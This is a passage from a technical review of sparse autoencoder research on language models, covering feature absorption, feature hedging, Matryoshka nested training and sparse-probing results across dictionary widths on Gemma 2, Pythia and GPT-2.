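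This strictness makes the rate an underestimate, because it excludes tokens on which several latents share the absorption or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also works only in layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B. From about layer 18, the model has already copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word has almost no effect. Absorption may well continue in later layers, but this method cannot detect it.

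Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation in SAEBench with a calculation that works at any layer. For each active latent, it multiplies the latent's strength by the dot product of its decoder direction and the probe direction, which gives the amount of the letter direction that the latent adds. Let M be the total for the main latents and A the total for all other latents that add a positive amount. Then

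absorption score = A / (A + M)

The score applies to tokens that the probe classifies correctly and on which M falls short of the amount of the letter direction in the activation itself. Other tokens that the probe gets right score 0, and the final result is the average over all of them. If the main latents supply 6 units and others supply 2, the token scores 0.25. The original rate would ignore this token because a main latent fired. (SAEBench's charts show 1 minus the score, so that higher is better.)

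The score catches more absorption but also gives more false positives. The method can require a minimum similarity to the probe and limit the number of absorbing latents, but SAEBench's published settings turn both off, so any active latent that points even slightly towards the probe adds to A. Latents that point slightly away do not subtract from it. On a token with 100 active latents, dozens could contribute without having absorbed anything. This background should grow with L0, because more latents are active, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow with width at the same L0. Comparisons between widths at the same L0 are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

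Recall is no substitute for either measure. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared absorption with how often a letter's main latent missed a token, using 36 SAEs from the SAEBench suite for Gemma 2 2B. The correlation was only 0.15, but it rose to 0.95 when they counted only the misses that another latent took over. An SAE with low recall may therefore have little absorption, and a fall in recall as SAEs get wider could have a cause other than absorption.

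### Precision and recall at different L0

Chanin and colleagues scored the first-letter latents of every residual-stream SAE in Gemma Scope with 16k or 65k latents. None matched the F1 of the linear probe, which has an advantage because, unlike the SAEs, it trains on the labels. But the researchers wanted to know whether latents that look like letter detectors behave like them, and many do not.

Much of the variation came from L0. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0. F1 was best in between, at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. These ranges are averages over 26 letters, and no single L0 suits all of them. The rare letter Z had its best F1 at the lowest L0 tested, while others peaked at around 30 to 50.

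Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that at low L0, a general latent fired in only 41% of the cases where a more specific one did, which is absorption. At a higher L0, the general latent's recall improved. It fired in 91% of the specific latent's cases, so those cases lay mostly within its own, as a person would expect. At the highest L0 the share reached 99%, but by then the general latent also fired on unrelated tokens, which lowered its precision.

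In TopK SAEs, general latents lose cases partly because only the k highest-ranked latents can fire on each token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that on most of the absorbed tokens the general latent's encoder still gave a positive value, but k other latents ranked higher. A larger k would let the general latent fire. In the toy model with an L1 penalty, by contrast, the general latent's encoder learned to cancel itself out on the child's inputs.

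### Absorption at different widths

Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate in layers 0 to 17. The rate was higher in the 65k SAEs than in the 16k SAEs, and higher at low L0 than at high L0. It varied widely between letters, but they found no obvious pattern by layer.

Narrower SAEs also did better in an editing experiment. The researchers tried to make the model name the wrong first letter for a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual strength. In layers 0 to 9, this worked better with 16k latents than with 65k, and best with an L0 between 75 and 150. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce such failures, because zeroing the S latent cannot remove the S direction from a word when another latent supplies it.

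Two widths from one collection of SAEs are weak evidence for a trend, but SAEBench tests three widths across several SAE designs. As width rose from 4k to 16k to 65k latents on Gemma 2 2B, absorption scores worsened in all six designs without nested training, averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The effect is therefore not specific to one way of enforcing sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested training, worsened only slightly. L1 SAEs had the most absorption overall.

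Karvonen and colleagues then applied the same score to Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k to 1M latents, at three layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Absorption again worsened at the larger widths in both models. These results extend the trend to a larger model and to layers where the original measure does not work.

The SAEs in the SAEBench suite were all trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones may show more absorption because they had not finished training. But absorption also rises with width in Gemma Scope, where the widest SAEs trained for longer. The incentive in the loss is another reason to expect this trend. The rise of absorption with width is therefore one of the better-supported trends in feature quality, at least for spelling in the Gemma 2 models.

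This does not hold on Pythia-160M, where SAEBench's measures based on labelled concepts, including absorption, followed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents spelling and similar concepts less robustly. If the model has only a weak "starts with S" feature, the probe direction is a poor standard for judging an SAE.

Absorption also depends on L0, the number of active latents. A higher L0 reduces absorption, so a wide SAE with many active latents may have less of it than a narrow one with few. But a higher L0 also lowers precision, which offsets some of the benefit, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption even in latents with high recall. They conclude that changing the width or L0 is not enough to solve the problem.

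### How far the spelling results generalise

Categories based on meaning may show less absorption than first letters do. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the child feature ("short") never appears without its parent ("starts with S"). Karvonen and colleagues expect absorption for any pair of concepts where one implies the other, such as pig and mammal. But a model reading about roast pork may represent "mammal" weakly or not at all, and in the toy models, absorption weakened when the child could occur without the parent.

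Even for spelling, an absorbing latent can overlap with the letter latent without being a subset of it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at every token on which each latent fired and found this pattern in nearly all the absorbing latents. About half of the tokens those latents fired on started with other letters. In one TopK SAE with 4k latents, for example, the main latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. Another latent fired on 306 of them instead, but it responded to the fragment "st" and also fired on "estanding". Many absorbing latents represented a word's meaning and fired on it in several languages, as with "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

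The letter latents did not match their labels well either. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe such latents as detecting roughly "the letter near the start". The tokens a latent fired on closely matched the tokens starting with its letter in only 5% of the combinations of SAE and letter. Part of what the benchmarks count as absorption may therefore be a mismatch between the SAE's categories and the labels. The result is the same for a user who wants a first-letter detector, but such a mismatch weakens the claim that the SAE has damaged a clean feature.

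In a small test based on meaning, the same study found that weekdays had their own latents, but in 60% of cases these did not fall within the latent for "time", compared with 13% in a control comparison. A general "time" latent that misses Tuesday looks much like an S latent that misses "short". But the researchers did not run an ablation to check whether the weekday latents carry the "time" direction, so the lack of overlap could also mean that the "time" latent covers something narrower than its name suggests.

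Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied word families on a larger scale, using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A typical family has a parent such as "fruit" and children such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Their theory assumes that each child's direction is a shared parent direction of length 1 plus a perpendicular part of length α that belongs to the child alone. If k children are active at once, an SAE can reconstruct them in two ways. One latent per child gives no error and a sparsity cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ, but loses the individual parts, for an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

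λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For instance, with two active children and α² = 0.25, this happens once λ reaches 0.5. The formula predicted the transition in simulated data well.

The theory uses "absorption" to mean almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues found. In the theory, the children merge into a shared parent latent, whereas in the spelling task the parent loses cases to its children. *HiPACE* distinguishes the two meanings and states that its formula does not predict absorption of the kind found in the spelling task.

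The formula also failed its first test on a real model. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that families with a higher threshold would less often share a single top latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. In a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, they found a correlation of +0.41 across 50 families. They traced much of this to family size, because any one latent is more likely to be the top latent by chance in a small family. Their results also contradicted the formula's prediction that width makes no difference, which they took as a sign that the theory itself may not fully apply to real SAEs.

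They then developed a second measure that compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the parent's direction versus the children's. They chose the method using the first 50 families, then applied it to new ones. The correlations were in the predicted direction, −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and groups of unrelated words did not reproduce them. This is good evidence that the SAE's dictionary reflects real word families. But layers 6 and 11 needed different versions of the measure, and the signal was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

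*HiPACE* therefore does not test the main question, which is whether a "fruit" latent fails to fire on apples, and whether it fails more often in a wider SAE. To test this, researchers would need to label every mention of a fruit in a body of text and count how many the "fruit" latent misses at several SAE widths.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a broader check that does not need labelled concepts. It tested how reliably latents fire on new texts similar to those that activate them, which is close to recall. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65k latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with 1M. The decline remained after the study controlled for how often latents fire, and sensitivity was higher at high L0. Absorption would produce both trends, and the averages cover many kinds of latents. However, the trends could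 also have other causes, such as latents responding to something narrower than the texts appear to share.

At least one drop in sensitivity probably has a cause other than absorption. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* found that as width rose from 3,072 to 12,288, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.65 to 0.59, while that of common latents fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. Absorption should mainly affect general latents, which tend to be common. The number of active latents also rose with width, which should have reduced absorption. These SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens, but the drop was smaller after 1 million, so too little training is not an obvious explanation either.

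## How narrow dictionaries mix features, and what nested training changes

Absorption is a reason to prefer narrower SAEs, but narrow SAEs can also mix features. When a feature has no latent of its own, part of it can end up in the latents of related features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. Reconstruction error causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

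### One latent for two features

Suppose that a parent feature and its child have perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ as their directions, and that the SAE has only one latent. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%. The other 60% contain neither. If the latent's encoder and decoder share one unit direction u, the SAE reconstructs each activation x as its projection onto u, and the average squared error is

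E‖x‖² − uᵀMu, where M = E[xxᵀ]

The first term is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 for every choice of u. The error is therefore lowest when uᵀMu is highest, which happens when u is the top eigenvector of M. In coordinates along f₁ and f₂, the rows of M are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The top eigenvector is about (0.96, 0.29), 17 degrees from the parent's direction.

| Direction of the latent | Error, parent alone | Error, parent with child | Average over all inputs |
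|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's own | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Tilted by 17 degrees | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

Tilting the latent makes the error slightly larger in the common case, where the parent appears without its child, and much smaller in the rarer case, where they appear together. The average error falls by 30%. However, the latent no longer represents only the parent, so when the parent appears without its child, the reconstruction still contains 0.28 units of the child. If the two frequencies are swapped, so that the parent usually appears with its child, the best direction is 40 degrees away from the parent's.

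Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for directions between the parent and the child in both settings and found a single minimum, at a mixture of the two. An L1 penalty did not remove the mixing. The child never occurs without the parent, so the latent does not fire on more inputs when its direction tilts towards the child.

### Correlation without a hierarchy

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but hedging requires only a correlation. To see why, suppose the latent fires with a strength of 1 exactly when f₁ is present. The squared error is lowest when the reconstruction equals the average activation in each case, with and without f₁. The best bias is then P(f₂ | not f₁)·f₂, and the best decoder direction, before rescaling, is

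f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)]·f₂

The bracket is positive if the two features tend to occur together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on all of these cases, with f₁ present on a quarter of the inputs, and found the pattern that the formula predicts:

| Relation | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Share of f₂ in the latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
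|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | None | Not needed |
| f₂ implies f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | Positive | Does not help |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Positive | Can remove it |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Negative | Does not help |

The penalty helps with positively correlated features because a latent with a positive f₂ component also fires when f₂ occurs alone, and these extra activations increase the penalty. A negative component causes no extra activations, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

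Negative components may cause more trouble than positive ones, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together in ordinary text. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for French poetry with a negative Harry Potter component. Someone reading the texts that activate the latent would have no reason to suspect that the component was there.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both features correctly when they were positively correlated or anti-correlated, even with a weak penalty. For a parent and child, the second latent leads to absorption instead. The parent's latent points partly towards the child until the child has its own latent, and then stops firing when the child is present. Widening the SAE therefore replaces mixing with absorption, at a width that depends on how common the child is.

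### Measuring hedging at different widths

In a language model, nobody knows which features an SAE is missing, so researchers cannot measure hedging by comparing latents with the true features. Chanin and colleagues instead add latents and observe how the old ones change. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, that part should disappear once the feature has its own latent. Their measure, the hedging degree, takes five steps:

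1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make a copy with 64 additional latents, which start in random directions.
3. Train both versions on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each of the original latents, take the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions, and measure how much of that difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions.
5. Subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

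The subtraction is necessary because projecting an arbitrary vector onto any 64 directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space preserves about a sixth of its length. The measure uses decoders because absorption mainly changes the parent's encoder, while hedging changes both the encoder and the decoder. A shift in the old decoders therefore points to hedging.

In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was by far the highest at 4,096 latents and below. It fell sharply as width increased but never reached zero. Differences between layers were small, and BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

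In one example, a single latent added to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The "rel" latent had apparently been representing part of the stylesheet feature.

The fall with width is real, but the hedging degree probably exaggerates how much of the mixing disappears. It measures how much the old latents change when a few more are added, not how pure they are. The standard test adds 64 latents, which enlarges the narrowest SAE by half but the widest by only 0.1%. If each new latent affects only a few old ones, the average change across all the old latents will fall as their number grows, even if many missing features remain mixed in. For the SAE with 8,192 latents, the hedging degree kept rising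 until the researchers had added about 250, so adding 64 reveals only part of the mixing.

### Mixing from too low an L0

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with five latents on five artificial features, two of which were active on average. The SAE learned all five correctly with an L0 of 2, but with 1.8 it mixed correlated features, even though training started from the correct solution. They proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so training moves away from it.

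Mixing features can greatly reduce reconstruction error. In a model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, a trained SAE limited to an L0 of 5 mixed features in its latents and had an error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true features, with the same limit, had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

This complicates comparisons between widths. A wider dictionary has latents for more of the features present in each token, so it may need more active latents to represent them. At the same L0, a wide SAE could fall further short of the number it needs than a narrow one. In the hedging experiments, L0 had only a minor effect compared with width, but the hedging degree detects components that move into new latents, so it would largely miss mixing between features that already have latents.

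### Could an intermediate width be best?

As width increases, hedging decreases and absorption increases, so a measure sensitive to both could be best at an intermediate width. Suppose, for illustration, that at 4k latents hedging lowers the score by 8 points and absorption lowers it by 2, and that each quadrupling of width halves the loss from hedging and doubles the loss from absorption. The total loss is then 10 points at 4k, 8 at 16k and 10 again at 65k.

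The best width would differ between concepts. A general concept with many common children would suffer from absorption at relatively small widths, because common features get their own latents first. A concept with no children would suffer from hedging but not absorption, so it would keep benefiting from extra width. A higher L0, which reduces absorption, would increase the best width.

This explanation of a peak is an inference from two separate trends. *Feature Hedging* measures hedging by width, and *SAEBench* measures absorption by width, but neither follows one measure of quality through the widths where absorption replaces hedging. SAEBench's narrowest SAEs have 4k latents, which is about the width where hedging stops falling steeply. A peak could therefore lie below the widths that researchers usually test, or be too shallow to detect with only three widths. The closest thing to direct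 evidence comes from varying the training loss of SAEs with nested dictionaries at a single width.

### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, aim to keep general latents intact while the dictionary grows. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and require several nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Their main SAEs have 65,536 latents and five levels, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss is

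Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the five values of m. A further term, as in ordinary TopK training, revives dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, whereas the last 34,816 contribute only to the full one. Training therefore tends to put broadly useful latents first and specific ones later.

The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Its activation contains one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word itself, each with a strength of 1. Suppose the S latent is in the innermost level and the "short" latent is in the outermost. If both fire, the full reconstruction is perfect, but the innermost level has an error of 1 because it lacks the word direction. If the "short" latent absorbs the S direction and the S latent stops firing, the full reconstruction is still perfect,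 but the innermost level's error rises to 2. Absorption now lowers the total loss only if freeing one active latent reduces the loss by more than this extra error adds.

Nested training protects against absorption only between levels. If the S latent and the "short" latent belong to the same level, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, so training rewards absorption as usual.

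Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with a tree of 20 features. Parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped firing when a child feature was present, but those in a Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept firing. They then looked at a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general latent for female words without such gaps.

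### Matryoshka SAEs at different widths

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and its five levels made training take about 50% longer. Both SAEs had the same width and were trained on the same data with the same settings, so neither width nor the amount of training explains the difference in absorption.

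Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents and averaged the results over three values of L0. As these SAEs got wider, their scores improved or stayed stable on almost all measures, while the scores of other designs often declined. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that absorption worsened slightly for this design, but the two results are not independent, because the studies share authors, baseline SAEs and training settings.

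To compare how much latents combine several features, Bussmann and colleagues also trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of dictionaries with 2,304 to 36,864 latents. For ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, the meta-SAEs explained more of the variance as width increased, reaching 55% at the largest size. For the nested portions of one Matryoshka SAE, the share explained stayed roughly constant and was 42% at the largest size. Latents therefore overlapped more with increasing width in the ordinary SAEs but not in the Matryoshka SAE.

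The remaining increase in absorption may come from within the levels. The standard levels are fixed fractions of the dictionary, so the innermost level would grow from 128 latents in a 4k SAE to 2,048 in a 65k one. A larger innermost level has room for both general latents and more specific ones that can absorb them. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would be to enlarge only the outermost level and keep the inner levels the same size.

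The benefits also depend on the model and the sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs at an L0 above 200, and that they showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage on a small model trained on chess games, where the board position gives researchers a set of known features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

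Google DeepMind has nonetheless adopted the method on a large scale. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs with an additional Matryoshka loss. Differences between widths in Gemma Scope 2 are therefore not directly comparable to those in the original Gemma Scope, which used the ordinary loss.

### Hedging in the inner levels

Nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. The innermost level has to reconstruct the whole activation with few latents, so it behaves like a very narrow SAE. Its general latents include parts of features that only later levels represent, because this lowers the innermost level's reconstruction error.

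Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. To make these errors cancel, Chanin and colleagues use a balance Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each level's loss by a weight β. It is a standard Matryoshka SAE if every weight is 1, and an ordinary SAE if only the outermost level has a weight above zero.

An initial test of nested training used artificial data with one parent and three equally common children, and an inner level of one latent. When the inner level's weight was very high, the parent's latent included parts of all three children. When the weight was zero, the children absorbed the parent. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the SAE learned almost exactly the right features.

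The cancellation is less complete when children differ in frequency. When three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best single weight was about 0.17. Even at that weight, the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child, and the rarest child's latent absorbed some of the parent. Features in a language model vary far more in frequency, so no single weight per level can suit them all. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

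They then trained balance Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, ten times for each setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiplier of 0.75, for example, the innermost level had a weight of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Results on sparse probing, feature splitting and one of the two tests of concept removal were best at a multiplier of around 0.75, and better than those of both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE. Absorption remained low. Results on the other test of concept removal were better at higher multipliers, and the researchers could not explain why.

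These results show that quality can peak between a setting with more absorption and one with more hedging. Each setting had ten training runs, so the peaks are better supported than most in this field. But all the runs used the same width, so the results only make it more plausible that quality also peaks at some width. They don't demonstrate it.

In an earlier experiment, Bussmann and colleagues also reduced the weight of the inner levels, but found more absorption. They made each level's weight proportional to the number of latents it adds. The size of the reduction may explain the difference. With five standard levels, their rule would give the innermost level about a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight, compared with about a third at a multiplier of 0.75. Their variant is therefore closer to an ordinary SAE.

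Even nested SAEs are far from perfect at recovering known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 features, including hierarchies and correlations, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite their poor reconstruction. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Strengthening the correlations between features improved reconstruction in most designs but slightly lowered F1, as hedging would. The benchmark uses only one SAE width, so it doesn't show how quickly the gap between SAEs and probes would close with more latents.

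### Other ways to prevent the decline

Nesting adds terms to the loss. Other designs change how the SAE finds its active latents, how it learns its dictionary, or the text it learns from.

BeFOND, the design by Vafaii and colleagues that kept improving up to 524k latents, has no encoder and estimates which latents are active over several rounds. An ordinary encoder compares the activation with each latent's direction in a single step, so if two latents have overlapping directions, a feature that belongs to one also raises the score of the other. In each round of BeFOND, the latents that already account for part of the activation lower the scores of those that overlap with them. The researchers proved that no single-step encoder of the usual form can generally calculate the correct probability that a feature is present when directions overlap.

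In ordinary training, a latent's direction changes mainly when the latent fires, so the SAE learns rare features slowly. BeFOND also rescales the dictionary updates to compensate for rarity. In theory, the SAE then learns rare and common features at the same rate close to the solution. This matters most for wide SAEs, whose additional latents mostly represent rare features.

BeFOND improved with width on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about a subject without changing others. Other designs, including Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, levelled off. At 524k latents, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's sparse probing score after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. Existing designs may therefore stop improving because of how they find and learn features, rather than because the model has no more features to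 find. Still, good scores on these two tests do not rule out absorption, because a latent can miss some of a concept's cases and still be the best detector for it.

More elaborate inference does not by itself make latents match the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These had the best reconstruction of all the designs but matched the true features poorly. As the features' directions overlapped more, reconstruction improved while F1 fell, because the more flexible inference let the SAEs fit accidental overlaps between features.

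*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training text instead. Absorption depends on the child feature always occurring with its parent, so the method disrupts co-occurrence patterns in the text. This consistently reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which is further evidence that absorption depends on the training procedure as well as the number of latents.

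### Width or the loss function?

The Matryoshka results show that extra width does not have to cause severe absorption. With the same number of latents, the same data and a similar L0, changing the loss cut the absorption rate by about 90%. In experiments with 65k latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption fell when they increased the number of nesting levels from three to five, and fell slightly further with ten. They conclude that the problems of wide SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits.

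Absorption occurs largely because the ordinary loss favors it, but a wider dictionary also gives it more opportunities. Hedging, or mixing features, lowers the squared error only when the SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, for the features present. More width reduces hedging under the ordinary loss, but nested training brings some of it back.

Nesting also avoids part of the problem, because a Matryoshka SAE with 65k latents contains a 2,048-latent SAE that has to work on its own. General concepts can stay in that smaller SAE as the rest of the dictionary grows. The Matryoshka SAE's stable scores show that one SAE can contain both general and specific latents, but they don't show that a large dictionary without nesting would keep its general latents under a better loss.

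The theoretical argument for blaming the loss has a gap, because trained SAEs may not reach the solutions that minimise it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features, many of them in parent-child pairs, and found no latent that merged two features as theory predicts for the loss-minimising solution. None of the SAEs recovered all the features. Most latents were only loosely aligned with any true feature, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training at one setting changed almost nothing.

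Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more than any change in the penalty or the number of nested pairs, raising the share of features with a closely matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. However, these SAEs used between 23% and 48% of their latents on each input, whereas SAEs for language models typically use less than 1%. They are therefore a poor guide to how real SAEs change with width, but they show that a minimum of the loss is not enough to predict what training will produce. Changing the loss removed most of the absorption in trained SAEs, which is stronger evidence that the loss drives absorption.

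## Finding a known concept with one or a few latents

People who use an SAE often start with a concept, such as French text or positive reviews, and look for the latent that represents it. Sparse probing tests how well this search can work by measuring how well a simple classifier can recover people's labels for the concept on a set of texts, using only one or a few latents. A wider SAE could score higher if it adds a latent for a concept the narrower SAE missed, or lower if it splits a concept the narrower SAE already had.

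### How sparse probing works

The version in SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. They include identifying a person's profession from a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament speech, the programming language of a file and the topic of a news article. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues take five steps:

1. Sample 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each to 128 tokens.
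2. Run the texts through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text. This is known as mean pooling.
3. Compare each latent's average on the positive training texts with its average on the negative ones, and keep the 1, 2 or 5 latents with the largest difference.
4. Train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, on those latents alone.
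5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Gao and colleagues use an earlier measure, the probe loss, on 61 tasks. They fit a separate classifier to every latent in the dictionary and keep the best result:

probe loss = min over i, w, b of −E[y·log s(w·zᵢ + b) + (1 − y)·log(1 − s(w·zᵢ + b))]

Here y is the label (1 or 0), zᵢ is the value the encoder computes for latent i, w and b are the classifier's two parameters, and s is the logistic function, s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A lower loss is better. On balanced data, a classifier that always outputs a probability of 0.5 has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

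The probe loss uses zᵢ before TopK sets the smaller values to zero. It can therefore miss absorption in which k other latents outrank the general one. A user would notice this absorption, though, because they see only the latents that fire.

### More candidates, smaller parts

If a wider dictionary kept every latent of the narrower one, the probe loss on the same texts could never get worse, because the probe could still choose any of the old latents. But researchers train each SAE from scratch, so the wider one may lack some of those latents. For example, it may have separate latents for French news and French legal text, and none for French in general.

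Accuracy in SAEBench could fall even if the old latents remained, because step 3 selects latents by the difference in their mean activation between positive and negative texts, not by their accuracy. Suppose an old latent fires with a strength of 2 on every positive text, an added latent fires with a strength of 10 on 30% of them, and neither fires on negative texts. The differences are 2 and 3, so step 3 selects the added latent, and accuracy on balanced data falls from 100% to 65%.

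Splitting lowers the one-latent score more directly. Suppose a concept divides into four equal parts, each with its own latent, and half of the texts contain the concept. The best single latent detects a quarter of the positive texts and gives no false alarms. It is right on all the negative texts (50% of the total) and on a quarter of the positive ones (12.5%), for an accuracy of 62.5%. All four latents together score 100%. More generally, j latents out of m equal parts give an accuracy of 50% + 50% × j/m:

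| Parts | One latent | Two latents | Five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

With five latents, splitting doesn't lower the score until there are more than five parts, and then the score drops quickly. Going from four parts to eight lowers the score by 6 points with one latent but by 19 points with five.

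Pooling can also hide splitting. Suppose the four latents divide French by type of word instead of type of text, so that each fires on a random quarter of French tokens. Each latent then has a 94% chance of firing at least once in a French text of ten tokens, which gives it an accuracy of 97% on its own. In a text of 128 tokens, it is almost certain to fire. A test that pools over a whole text should therefore be much less sensitive to splitting and absorption than one that uses a single token.

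### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the SAEBench suite

Gao and colleagues found that the probe loss generally improved with the number of latents on their grid of SAEs for GPT-2 small. As k increased, the loss improved and then got worse. TopK SAEs mostly did better than L1 SAEs, and both did much better than individual entries of the residual stream. Because the probe loss uses only the best latent, these results don't show whether a group of latents would also have improved with width.

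A wider SAE would improve somewhat even without better features, because it has more directions to choose from. The value zᵢ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so each latent is a linear probe with a fixed direction. An SAE with one latent for every possible direction would match the best linear probe on every task, even though it would have no meaningful features. But extra directions help very little unless training chooses them well. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best of 2,048 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the best direction for a task, and the best of 2 million would have about 0.18. The improvement on GPT-2 is therefore more likely to come from directions that the SAEs learned.

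Gao and colleagues tracked the probe loss of GPT-4 SAEs with 128,000, 1 million and 16 million latents during training. The loss fell throughout, although training used no labels. The SAEs beat the baseline of 0.600, which is the loss when the probe uses the best single entry of the residual stream instead of a latent. In the 16-million-latent SAE, latents that matched the tasks started to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. A very wide SAE could therefore do badly on this test because its training stopped too early.

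In the SAEBench suite, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores varied little between SAEs with 4k, 16k and 65k latents, or between different designs and levels of sparsity. All the SAEs did far better than probes on individual entries of the residual stream, which were 65% accurate on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope SAEs scored higher at later layers. The researchers reported consistent trends from 16k to 1M latents for some other measures, but not for sparse probing.

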